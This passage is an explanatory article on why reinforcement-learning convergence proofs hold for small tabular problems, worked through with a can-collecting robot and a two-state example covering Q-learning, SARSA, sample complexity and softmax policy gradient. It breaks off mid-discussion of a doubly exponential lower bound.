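# Why proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy hold in small finite problems and not in large ones

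## What it means for a learner to converge to an optimal policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program, or *agent*, observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and enters a new situation. Over many rounds, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers use the method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, large language models that follow instructions and reason.

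Mathematicians have proved that, with several of these algorithms, the agent ends up behaving in the best possible way. The proofs are correct, but they cover small, tidy problems, and this conclusion combines several claims, some of which can be true when others are false.

### A robot that collects cans

The usual model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

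Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery level, high or low. At each step it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home and recharge. Searching is more productive but drains the battery, and if the battery dies, the robot needs rescuing.

To make the example solvable, suppose a search brings in 4 cans, waiting brings in 1 and leaves the battery unchanged, and recharging brings in none and leaves the battery high. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it high one time in three and low otherwise. A search that starts with a low battery leaves it low four times in five, and otherwise the battery dies. If it dies, the robot collects nothing, its owners fetch and recharge it, and the search counts as minus 10 cans.

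A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. "Always search" is a policy, and so is "search when high, recharge when low". Comparing policies requires a single score, the *return*, which is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the infinite sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a can ten steps away counts about a third as much as a can now. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps in this example, the effective horizon, meaning the time scale over which future rewards still matter.

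The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. Its *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A policy is *optimal* if its expected return is at least as high as that of every other policy from every state. Q* stands for the Q-values under an optimal policy, and for the robot they come to six numbers:

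| Battery | Search | Wait | Recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| Low | 21.9 | 21.25 | 22.5 |

The best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Recharging earns no immediate reward, whereas searching on a low battery averages 1.2 cans even after subtracting the penalty for rescues, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would keep searching. Always searching has a lower value, about 20.9 from a high battery and 17.7 from a low one.

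All six numbers satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_b Q*(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions b available there. The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the agent acts as well as possible from then on. For instance, searching on a high battery is worth 4 + 0.9 × (⅓ × 25 + ⅔ × 22.5), which is 25. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that a policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal exactly when its own values satisfy the Bellman equation, so we can check whether it is optimal without comparing it with every other policy.

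### Why an optimal policy always exists

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), David Blackwell proved in 1965 that with finitely many actions, there is a policy that is optimal from every state and uses the same rule at every step, whatever the history. This isn't obvious, because one policy could have been best from a high battery and another from a low one. Policies can also be far more elaborate than the robot's, with choices that depend on everything that has happened, the time, or chance.

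*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives a short proof for finite discounted problems. The proof starts with any guess at the values of the states, then replaces each state's guess with the highest total, over the available actions, of immediate reward plus the discounted guessed value of what comes next. If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in every state, the updated sets differ by at most γd, because the guesses enter only through the discounted term. An operation that shrinks distances like this is a *contraction*, and repeating it converges to the same fixed point from any starting guess. For the robot, the fixed point is the pair of state values 25 and 22.5.

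The next step is to choose, in each state, an action that attains the maximum at the fixed point. Such an action always exists because there are finitely many actions. The resulting policy is *deterministic*, meaning it does not choose actions at random, and *stationary*, meaning its choice in a given state does not depend on the time or on past states and actions. Its values equal the fixed point.

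Can a more elaborate rival do better? Let the rival play one step and then cash in at the fixed-point value of wherever it lands. It gets at most the fixed-point value of the state it started from, since that value already assumes the best single step. Repeating the argument gives the same ceiling for a rival that cashes in after a thousand steps. But the cashed-in part carries a weight of γ to the power of the number of steps, which dwindles to nothing, so a rival that never cashes in is under the ceiling too. Dice don't help because a random choice earns an average of the actions' values, and an average never exceeds the largest of them. A clock doesn't help because the future from a low battery looks the same on every day the robot has one. (If the owners planned to scrap the robot tonight, it would look different, and recharging at the last step would be pointless. Such problems fit the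 theorem once the time counts as part of the state.)

The theorem guarantees an optimal policy, but there may be more than one, so Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy. If the penalty for a rescue is lowered from 10 cans to 7, searching on a low battery has exactly the same value as recharging. Either action is then optimal in that state, and so is any mixture of the two.

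He also distinguishes between being optimal from every state and being optimal from one particular start. The second property is much weaker, because a policy can choose badly in states it never reaches without doing any worse. In one of his examples, two routes lead to the goal, and each of two policies follows a different route correctly but would make mistakes on the other. Both are optimal from the start, but a policy that chooses between their actions with equal probability at every junction misses the goal half the time.

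### Learning without the rulebook

Owners who know all the probabilities and rewards can compute the table above without learning anything. This is called *planning*. In reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know those numbers and has to find a good policy from experience alone, and algorithms differ in how they do this.

One difference is how the agent represents its Q-values. The robot's six Q-values fit in a lookup table with a separate cell for each state and action (the *tabular* case), so changing one value doesn't affect the others. With *function approximation*, the agent computes its estimates from parameters that many states share, such as the weights of a neural network, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

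Each update moves an estimate towards a target. An agent could wait to see the total reward that follows an action and use that as the target. Most of the algorithms in question *bootstrap* instead, which means they use a target that contains another estimate. After one step the agent has a reward r and a next state s′, and the target is r plus γ times its current estimate of the value of s′.

The estimate of s′ used in the target depends on which policy the agent is learning about. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in s′, whatever the agent does next. This makes it *off-policy*, meaning that it learns about one policy from data collected under another. SARSA, a similar algorithm, uses the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes in s′. It is *on-policy* because it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

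The mistakes are partly deliberate. *Exploration* means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn what they lead to, and it can reduce the agent's reward. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a three-state problem in which moving right from a certain state exposes the agent to a penalized action later on. For an agent that never explores, moving right is worth 75.8 and moving left 74.9. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, it sometimes takes the penalized action, and moving left is worth more, 58.8 to 58.6. The correct ranking therefore depends on how much the agent explores.

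### Four claims that travel together

The claim that a learning algorithm "converges to the optimal policy" may mean that the estimates converge, that the policy converges, that the limit is optimal, or that the agent reaches it in feasible time.

Either the value estimates or the policy can converge without the other. In *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, Lee (2026) shows that when all values are recomputed repeatedly, as in the existence proof, the greedy policy (the one that takes the highest-valued action in each state) becomes optimal after finitely many rounds, while the values are still wrong. In the robot example, starting from zeros, the greedy policy is optimal from the second round on. The values after two rounds are 5.92 and 3.6, against true values of 25 and 22.5, and they take thirty rounds to get within one can of the true values. Only the ranking of the actions matters for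 behaviour, and as Lee points out, adding the same constant to every entry of Q* doesn't change the ranking.

Conversely, if a Q-learning agent explores forever at a fixed rate, its table can converge to Q* but its behaviour never becomes optimal, because it keeps taking random actions. Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off between persistent exploration, which keeps the agent able to adapt, and fading exploration, which lets its actions settle. When actions are exactly tied for best, tiny fluctuations in the estimates can flip the greedy choice between them forever, but this is harmless because the actions are equally good.

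A learner can also converge to a policy that is not optimal. For example, a robot that never explores might start with a high battery and a table of zeros, and happen to wait first. It gets one can, which raises the entry for waiting above zero, so it keeps waiting forever. Its policy has converged from the first step, and the entry for waiting converges to 10, the correct value of waiting forever, but a better policy would have given it 25. Singh and colleagues point out that purely greedy learning need not reach an optimum, though they also list impressive successes with it, including the best backgammon program of its day.

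When the estimates approach Q*, the greedy policy approaches optimal performance, and the discount factor γ affects how much a given estimation error can reduce that performance. If every estimated state value is within ε of the true optimal value, the greedy policy loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ) in value, by Grand-Clément's bound. That is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99.

A classical convergence theorem describes a learner's behavior as the number of samples goes to infinity while the problem stays the same size. Chen and colleagues write that such results gave insight but "limited guidance" on how much data a large modern problem needs, because such problems have many states and actions and long horizons. They ask instead for the *sample complexity*, the number of samples that guarantees, with high probability, an error below a chosen threshold. This number can be extremely large even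 for an algorithm that is known to converge.

### What the proofs assume

The exact conditions vary slightly between theorems. The versions in Singh and colleagues' paper and in the 2025 course notes *Q-Learning* share the following conditions, apart from technicalities such as rewards of finite variance.

1. There are finitely many states and actions.
2. The agent observes the state fully. With this in place one stationary policy can maximise the value of every state at once, which *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) notes is not true in general when the agent sees only part of the state.
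3. The environment is stationary: its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time.
4. The agent tries every action in every state without end. For this it has to be able to get back to every state, so Singh and colleagues assume that each state is reachable from each other one. Endless trying is compatible with fading exploration. An agent that acts at random with probability c/n on its nth visit to a state, for some c between 0 and 1, explores less and less but never stops, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit.
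5. Each state-action pair has its own separately stored value, and an update changes only the entry for the pair just visited.
6. The step sizes, which set how far each update moves an estimate, shrink at the right pace. Their sum must be infinite, so that the agent can recover from any starting guess, and the sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise in single experiences averages out. A step size of 1/n on the nth visit meets both conditions.
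7. The agent has unlimited time.

Under these conditions, the estimates of tabular Q-learning converge to Q* with probability one, so the policy that is greedy with respect to their limit is optimal. The agent's own behaviour becomes optimal only if its exploration fades, and SARSA needs fading exploration even for its estimates to converge to Q*. The theorems assume unlimited time, so they do not guarantee that any of this happens in a feasible time.

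## Q-learning with a table of values

The convergence theorems fit Q-learning best, and a problem with two states is enough to follow the algorithm step by step. In state A, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in A, while "go" gives no reward and moves it to B. In B, "stay" gives a reward of 2 and keeps the agent there, while "back" gives no reward and returns it to A. Nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

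No reward exceeds 2, so no policy does better than staying in B forever, and Q*(B, stay) = 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Going from A to B gives no reward now and a value of 20 one step later, so Q*(A, go) = 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying in A forever would yield only 10, so the value of A is 18. Staying in A once and then going gives Q*(A, stay) = 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, and returning from B to A gives Q*(B, back) = 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

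The best policy is to go to B and stay there. Taking the wrong action in A lowers the return by only 0.8, because the agent can correct the mistake one step later.

### Value iteration

Someone who knows the rules can compute these numbers by *value iteration*. It starts from any table, here all zeros, and repeatedly recomputes every entry by applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to the previous table. Each pass through the table is called a sweep.

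| Sweep | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, back | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 1.71 | 14.58 |
| 4 | 4.08 | 4.88 | 6.88 | 3.08 | 13.12 |
| Q* | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 16.2 | 0 |

Each sweep multiplies the largest error by 0.9. After two sweeps, the state values (the larger entry in each state) are 1.9 for A and 3.8 for B. An agent that looks one step ahead with these values gets 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71 for staying in A and 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42 for going, so it already acts optimally, although the values are still off by about 16. An agent that picks the larger entry directly from the table needs a third sweep, because after two sweeps the entry for "stay" is still higher than the entry for "go", at 1.9 to 1.8. From the fourth sweep on, all four entries are too low by exactly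 the same amount, so the differences between them are correct. Getting every entry to within 1 of its true value takes 29 sweeps.

The factor of 0.9 in this example follows from a general result. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) treats a sweep as one operation on the whole table, called the *Bellman optimality operator*. Like the update of state values in the existence proof, this operator is a contraction, which means that applying it to any two tables shrinks the largest difference between their matching entries to at most γ times what it was. A sweep leaves Q* unchanged, so each sweep brings any other table closer to Q*.

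### The update and the theorem

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, which does without knowledge of the rules, in his doctoral thesis of 1989. After a step from s to s′ with action a and reward r, the agent changes one entry of its table:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b)]

The expression in square brackets is the target, and α, between 0 and 1, is the step size.

Suppose α is ½, the table starts at zero, and the agent stays in A, goes to B, stays there, comes back, goes, stays, comes back and goes again. Staying in A raises that entry to 0.5. The first "go" changes nothing, because both entries for B are still zero. Staying in B then raises its entry to 1, but A's entries don't reflect this until the agent goes to B a second time, which raises "go" to 0.45. The third "go" raises it to 1.10, above the 0.5 for "stay", so the actions in A are now ranked correctly.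 A reward affects the entries for earlier steps one step at a time, and only when the agent takes those steps again.

Watkins and Peter Dayan published the full convergence proof in 1992 in *Q-Learning*. Their theorem has the conditions listed above and also requires rewards to be bounded. The step sizes for each pair must have an infinite sum, which requires infinitely many visits, so the condition on step sizes already implies the condition of endless trying. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many visits is strong, but they argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment under a weaker requirement. The experiences need not form a continuous path, so a simulator could supply them in any order.

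They also state that the theorem depends on the table, and that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other ways of representing the values.

### Why the estimates converge

The two-state problem is too tidy to show the hard part of the proof, so suppose that staying in B pays 0 or 4 on the toss of a coin instead of a certain 2. Q* is the same as before, but single experiences now mislead. The Q-learning update is equivalent to

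Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [(HQ)(s, a) − Q(s, a) + w]

where HQ is the table that a full sweep would produce, and w is the difference between the target the agent got and the average target it could have expected. With a current entry of 10 for staying in B, the target is 9 or 13, the average is 11, and w is −2 or +2. For any given table w averages zero, so each update is a partial step of value iteration plus unbiased noise.

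*Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) builds a proof on this reading. Suppose that from some time on no entry is off by more than 20. By the contraction argument, the average targets are then off by at most 18. Each visit moves an entry part of the way to its average target, and because the step sizes add up to infinity, these moves eventually bring it as close as we like, apart from the noise. The noise averages out because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. So after some later time, no entry is off by more than 19. The same argument then applies starting from 19, and repeating it shrinks the bound by 5% each round, so the bound tends to zero.

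This works because the entries are separate. An update in state A doesn't change the entries for state B, so an entry that has come within the bound stays there until the others do too. When states share parameters, an update in A can move the values for B back outside the bound, and convergence can fail.

Tsitsiklis had to extend the existing theory of noisy iterations to make the argument rigorous. The usual method tracks a smooth measure of error, such as Euclidean distance, but a sweep is sure to shrink only the largest single error and can increase the Euclidean distance. If two tables differ only in the larger entry for B, by 1, then after a sweep they differ by 0.9 in two entries, "go" in A and "stay" in B, and the Euclidean distance between them grows from 1 to about 1.27.

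The extra work allowed more general conditions. Rewards may be unbounded as long as their variance is finite. More importantly, the agent may choose its actions based on what it has learned, as nearly every real agent does. According to Tsitsiklis, the 1992 proof rules this out because it implicitly fixes the step sizes of all pairs in advance. Tommi Jaakkola, Michael Jordan and Satinder Singh developed a similar proof at the same time.

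The original proof turns the learner's experiences into a card game. Each card records one experience and its step size. The cards are stacked in order, with the latest on top, above a bottom card that holds the initial table. To take action a in state s, a player goes down from the top to the first card that records a in s, and tosses a biased coin whose probability of heads equals that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written on it, and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player looks further down for another match. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value and stops.

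Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-learning table after n experiences holds exactly the optimal values of this game with n cards. The rest of the proof shows that the game comes to resemble the real problem as the deck grows. The game also makes the conditions on step sizes easier to understand. If the step sizes for a state-action pair had a finite sum (and none equalled 1), the chance of getting tails on every matching card would not shrink to zero as the deck grew, and the arbitrary initial values would influence the table forever. Regehr and Ayoub rewrote this proof for students, using only one outside theorem.

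### Step sizes that are allowed but useless

Some step-size schedules satisfy the conditions but are far too slow to be useful. One example is a step size of 1/n on the nth visit, in the original problem without the coin. If the agent always stays in B and the entry for staying starts at zero, the error after n visits is about 18.7 divided by the tenth root of n. The agent has to stay in B about five trillion times to reduce the error to 1. With γ = 0.99, the required number of visits has 230 digits.

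A step size of 1/n gives equal weight to every target, including the early ones that the agent computed when its table was nearly empty. If the step size shrinks more slowly, the weight of those early targets falls faster. With 1/(1 + 0.1n), which meets the same two conditions, the error after n visits is 200/(10 + n), so 190 visits are enough to reduce it to 1. A constant step size reduces the weight of early targets fastest but never averages out the noise. If staying in B gives a reward of 0 or 4 and α is always 0.1, the entry keeps fluctuating around 20 with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

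### Greedy agents and SARSA

A purely greedy agent can get stuck in A, as the robot got stuck waiting for cans. If it starts in A with a table of zeros and tries "stay" first, it stays forever and never discovers B.

If the agent breaks ties at random, it may still find the optimal policy. It does so if it goes to B first and then stays there once. If it comes straight back instead, its table is still at zero and it chooses at random again. Overall, it ends in B with probability one third and in A with probability two thirds.

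The usual cure is to choose a random action some of the time. For Q-learning this makes the table converge whatever the agent does otherwise. SARSA's update differs only in the target, which contains the agent's actual next action a′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

If a tenth of all actions are random, the values that solve SARSA's equation are 15.7 for staying in A, 16.4 for going to B, 18.4 for staying in B and 14.7 for going back to A. All of them are below Q*, but the ranking is still right. Once more than about 59% of actions are random, the ranking changes and "stay" becomes the better action in A. The ranking also changed with more randomness in the three-state problem of Singh and colleagues.

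SARSA's table therefore converges to Q* only if exploration fades without ever stopping, which Singh and colleagues call "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". If exploration fades too fast, the agent may never try some actions. Suppose the agent in A currently ranks "stay" first and, from its second visit on, picks an action at random with probability 1/m² on the mth visit. These probabilities have a finite sum, and the chance that the agent never tries "go" is about 72%. With probability 1/m instead, the agent is certain to try "go" eventually, but the chance that it has not done so after 10,000 visits is still about 1%, even in this problem, where discovery takes a single step.

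### How many samples it takes

Chen and colleagues work out the sample complexity of Q-learning for two ways of supplying the data. In the *synchronous* version, a simulator provides one sample for every state-action pair in each round. If there are N such pairs and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then every entry is within ε of Q*, with high probability, after about

N / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the *asynchronous* version the agent follows a single path and updates only the pair it has just visited. It then needs about

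1 / (μ (1 − γ)⁴ ε²) + t_mix / (μ (1 − γ))

steps. Here μ is the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on its rarest pair, and t_mix, the mixing time, is roughly how long it takes until the agent's position no longer depends on where it started.

In the two-state problem, an error below 0.4 in every table entry guarantees that Q-learning ranks the actions in state A correctly, because their values differ by 0.8 (or 0.98 when γ is 0.99). The rewards go up to 2, so halving them to fit the formulas also halves the allowed error, to 0.2.

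| Source of data | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, or an agent that always acts at random | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Agent that acts at random in B but chooses "go" in A only 1% of the time | 25.5 million | 255 billion |

The mixing term adds a few tens of thousands of steps at most. Because constants and logarithms are left out, only the ratios between step counts mean much. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of steps by 10,000, and an agent that seldom leaves A needs 25 times as many steps as one that moves freely.

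These are worst-case figures, which must hold for every problem of the same size. The two-state problem has no randomness, so a synchronous learner can use a step size of 1, which turns Q-learning into value iteration. It then reaches the required accuracy for γ = 0.9 in 38 sweeps, or 152 samples.

Chen and colleagues also present a problem with only four states and two actions on which Q-learning, with either constant or suitably shrinking step sizes, needs about 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) rounds to get its mean-square error down to ε². A tighter proof therefore could not remove the fourth power from the bound.

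The maximum in the target is partly responsible. Suppose two actions are equally good, and each estimate is too high by 1 or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger of the two is too high three times out of four, so on average it overstates the value by 0.5. The noise still has mean zero for a given table, as stated earlier, but the table is itself the result of earlier noise, and the maximum favours entries which that noise made too high. With only one action per state there is nothing to maximise over, and the number of samples the corresponding algorithm needs grows only as the third power of 1/(1 − γ).

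Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan with them also need a number of samples that grows with only the third power of 1/(1 − γ), which is the best any method can do in the worst case. This reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. In 1994, Tsitsiklis noted that Q-learning uses each experience only once and in that sense wastes information, and he left open whether one of these model-building methods was provably faster. Watkins and Dayan had already described a continuum between the two approaches. An agent that stores its experiences and replays them endlessly ends up computing the optimal policy for the model estimated from those experiences.

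The finite-sample theorems also allow a constant step size, chosen to suit the total number of steps planned. A constant step size fails the condition of the 1992 theorem because its squares add up to infinity. But a finite guarantee only requires the leftover noise to be below ε, and a small enough constant step size achieves this.

### Policies that change during learning

The asynchronous bound assumes that the agent gathers its data with one fixed policy. In practice the agent acts on its current estimates, so each update changes the policy that produces the next data. The 1994 proof allows this but gives no convergence rate. Later work gives rates for such agents if the step size for each state-action pair depends on the number of visits to that pair.

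*Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) removed that condition for one common kind of policy. With probability ε (here the exploration rate, not an error), the agent picks an action uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its current Q-value. For step sizes that shrink with the total number of steps, the paper proves that the mean squared error of the largest entry goes to zero and derives the rate. The proof requires the policy to change smoothly with the table, so it doesn't cover a strictly greedy policy.

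The guarantee covers only the values in the table, not how the agent acts. Even with Q*, such an agent with ε = 0.1 would choose "go" in state A 67% of the time and "stay" the other 33%, no matter how long it ran, because a gap of 0.8 between two Q-values only makes the better action about twice as likely. The constants in the rate are also unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give a sample count like those above. For Q-learning with features instead of a table, Liu and colleagues can only show that the parameters end up in a bounded region.

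### Average reward

Discounting is a poor fit for some problems. The operator of a factory or data network cares about long-run throughput, and moving γ towards 1 to reflect this makes the sample bounds grow very large. The alternative is to drop the discount and maximise the average reward per step. In the two-state problem the best average is 2, from staying in B. A Q-value now measures the total reward lost by taking an action, compared with earning 2 at every step. Staying in B loses nothing, going from A to B loses 2, staying in A for one step and then going to B loses 3, and leaving B loses 4. Adding the same constant to all four values gives an equally good solution.

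With γ = 1, a sweep no longer shrinks the largest error. Researchers instead use the *span*, which is half the difference between the highest and lowest errors and doesn't change when all the errors shift by the same amount. By this measure, the value iteration above was finished after four sweeps. In *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, Chen and Nanda (2025) derived what they believe is the first finite-time rate for the final table of average-reward Q-learning on a single path of experience. With suitable step sizes, the squared span of the error falls roughly as 1/k after k steps.

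They also found that step sizes matter in a way they don't in discounted problems. A discounted agent can use one step size for the whole table, shrinking with the total number of steps, and still reach Q*. An average-reward agent that does this converges to the wrong values unless it visits all pairs equally often. Even at a correct solution, every target exceeds its entry by the average reward, so the entries keep climbing, and those that the agent updates more often climb faster.

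The agent that chooses "go" only 1% of the time updates "stay" in A about a hundred times as often as "stay" in B. Each update in B adds twice as much, but there are so few of them that the entry for A grows faster. The entry for "back" in B, whose target is the value of A, soon exceeds the entry for "stay" in B. The greedy policy is then to leave B and remain in A, which earns half the best average reward. Chen and Nanda avoid this by giving each state-action pair its own step size, which shrinks with the number of visits to that pair, so that all entries grow at the same rate.

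Their rate rests on the assumption that a sweep shrinks the span of the difference between any two tables. The two-state problem violates this assumption, because if two tables disagree only about how much better B is than A, a sweep can leave the span of their difference unchanged. In *Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the agent can reach one particular state from everywhere under every fixed deterministic policy. The two-state problem violates this assumption too, since an agent that always stays never gets from one state to the other. If every action had a 1% chance of landing the agent in A, both assumptions would hold.

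Under their assumption, the number of samples grows as 1/ε², so a tenfold gain in accuracy requires 100 times as much data. In earlier results without the contraction assumption, it grew as 1/ε⁶ or 1/ε⁹, so the same gain required a million or a billion times as much. The new method, "lazy" Q-learning, samples from a modified problem in which half of all moves leave the agent where it is. This doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it breaks up cycles that would otherwise let errors persist, and it lets the researchers construct a measure of error that shrinks with every sweep. How fast it shrinks depends on K, the longest average time that any policy takes to reach the special state. For K = 10, the shrinking factor in their construction is within 0.00001 of 1, and it gets exponentially closer to 1 as K grows.

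## Policy gradient with one parameter per state and action

Q-learning stores values and works out its behaviour from them. A *policy gradient* method stores the behaviour itself, as a set of adjustable parameters, and moves them in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Engineers use such methods mostly with neural networks, including large language models, but the cleanest convergence theorems again concern a table, with one parameter θ(s, a) for each state and action. The *softmax* policy turns these parameters into probabilities:

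π(a | s) = exp θ(s, a) / Σ_b exp θ(s, b)

Raising θ(s, a) makes action a more likely in state s and the other actions there less likely, without changing the probabilities in any other state. No action ever has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because that would require an infinite difference between parameters. If the only optimal policy is deterministic, the agent can approach but never reach it.

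### The gradient

The *advantage* of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where both values are those of the current policy. It measures what the agent gains by taking action a once and then going back to its policy, compared with following the policy all along. If the agent's first state comes from a probability distribution μ, and V(μ) is the expected return, then

∂V(μ)/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

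Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with a visit t steps after the start weighted by γᵗ. Each update adds the gradient times a step size η to the parameters. An action's parameter rises if the action is better than the policy's average, but it rises slowly if the agent seldom visits the state or seldom takes the action.

In the earlier two-state problem, with γ = 0.9, suppose both starting states are equally likely and the agent initially takes each action 50% of the time. Staying has an advantage of 1.225 in B and 0.275 in A, with gradients of 3.06 and 0.69, so the first update makes the agent less likely to go from A to B. This is a mistake in the long run but correct for the current policy, because an agent that leaves B half the time gains too little from going there. Going to B becomes the better action in A once the agent stays in B more than about 70% of the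 time, which takes two updates with a step size of 0.1.

### Why the climb reaches the top

The return is not a concave function of the parameters, because its graph can dip below a straight line between two of its points. A concave function of unrestricted parameters is either constant or falls without limit in some direction, while the return always stays between fixed bounds. If the return were concave, any uphill path with sensible steps would lead to the maximum. Without concavity, the standard guarantee was for a long time only that the gradient would approach zero, which could happen at a bad policy.

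Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that with exact gradients the values do converge to the optimal ones. Their starting point is an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

V*(s₀) − V(s₀) = (1 / (1 − γ)) · Σ_s d*(s) · Σ_a π*(a | s) · A(s, a)

The left side is how far the current policy's expected return from a starting state s₀ falls short of the optimal return. On the right, d* and π* are the visit frequencies and action probabilities of an optimal policy, and A is the advantage under the current policy. If the current policy falls short, the right side is positive, so some action has a positive advantage in a state that the optimal policy visits. As long as the agent also visits that state, none of the three factors in the gradient for that state and action is zero, so the gradient cannot vanish at any finite setting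 of the parameters where the policy is suboptimal.

The parameters could still diverge to infinity as the policy approaches a suboptimal one. Agarwal and colleagues show that with a small enough step size, no update lowers the value of any state, so the values converge. If they converged to less than the optimum, some action would keep a positive advantage while its probability fell toward zero. That action's parameter would eventually be rising, so its probability could approach zero only if another action's parameter grew without bound. The hardest part of the proof shows that this can't happen.

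The theorem requires the starting distribution μ to give every state a positive probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that this condition can matter. In their counterexample, the agent can't move between states. If it never starts in one of them, the gradient there is zero and the policy there never improves. An engineer with a simulator can start the agent in any state, but a robot that always starts at its charger doesn't meet the condition.

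The step size in the theorem is also very small, at most (1 − γ)³/8 for rewards between 0 and 1, or 0.000125 when γ is 0.9.

Mei and colleagues added a rate by proving that after t updates the error is at most C/t for some constant C. They also proved that in any problem the error eventually stays above some smaller constant divided by t, so no analysis could improve on the 1/t rate. Learning slows near the optimum because a policy that nearly always takes the best action is almost as good as that action, so the action has little advantage over the policy. Cutting the error to a tenth can take ten times as many updates, whereas value iteration with γ = 0.9 needs only 22 more sweeps.

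### An optimal action that almost disappears

The constant C contains 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the optimal action has in any state at any point of the run. The proof guarantees that c is above zero, but not that it is large. Mei and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With one state and no future, the gradient is just the probability times the advantage. Suppose the agent starts out taking the worst action 94% of the time:

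| Reward | Probability | Advantage | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.851 | 0.0085 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.751 | 0.0376 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | −0.049 | −0.0461 |

The best action has the largest advantage, but the parameter of the second-best action rises more than four times as fast because the agent takes that action five times as often. With a step size of 0.4, the second-best action soon has most of the probability. The probability of the best action rises a little at first, then falls to about 0.4% after roughly 2,000 updates. By then the policy earns almost 0.9, so the best action's advantage is only 0.1, and one update raises its parameter by about 0.00015. Mei and colleagues report that the algorithm needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. If the best action instead starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates.

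With a single state, starting with equal probabilities for all actions solves this problem. The probability of the best action then never falls, and with three actions the error after t updates is at most 45/t.

### Doubly exponential time

Equal starting probabilities are no cure when there are many states, because the agent can learn its way into a bad corner, as it briefly began to do in state A. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a family of problems in which this happens over and over. The agent has exact gradients, it starts in every state with equal probability, and no state has more than three actions. To bring the average error down to 0.07, in a problem where the best achievable values are close to 1, it needs at least

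(c₁ / η) · |S|^(2^(c₂ / (1 − γ)))

updates, where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) sits in an exponent of an exponent.

If we ignore some auxiliary states, each problem is a chain of states, and the agent has three choices at each one. It can quit for a sure reward of about one half, take a gamble that gives a slightly smaller reward but has a small chance of moving it two places down the chain, or move one place down for no immediate reward. The best policy is to move down every time, because the reward at the bottom is nearly 1. But an agent that hasn't yet learned what to do further down usually quits there, so at first moving down is worth less than quitting immediately.

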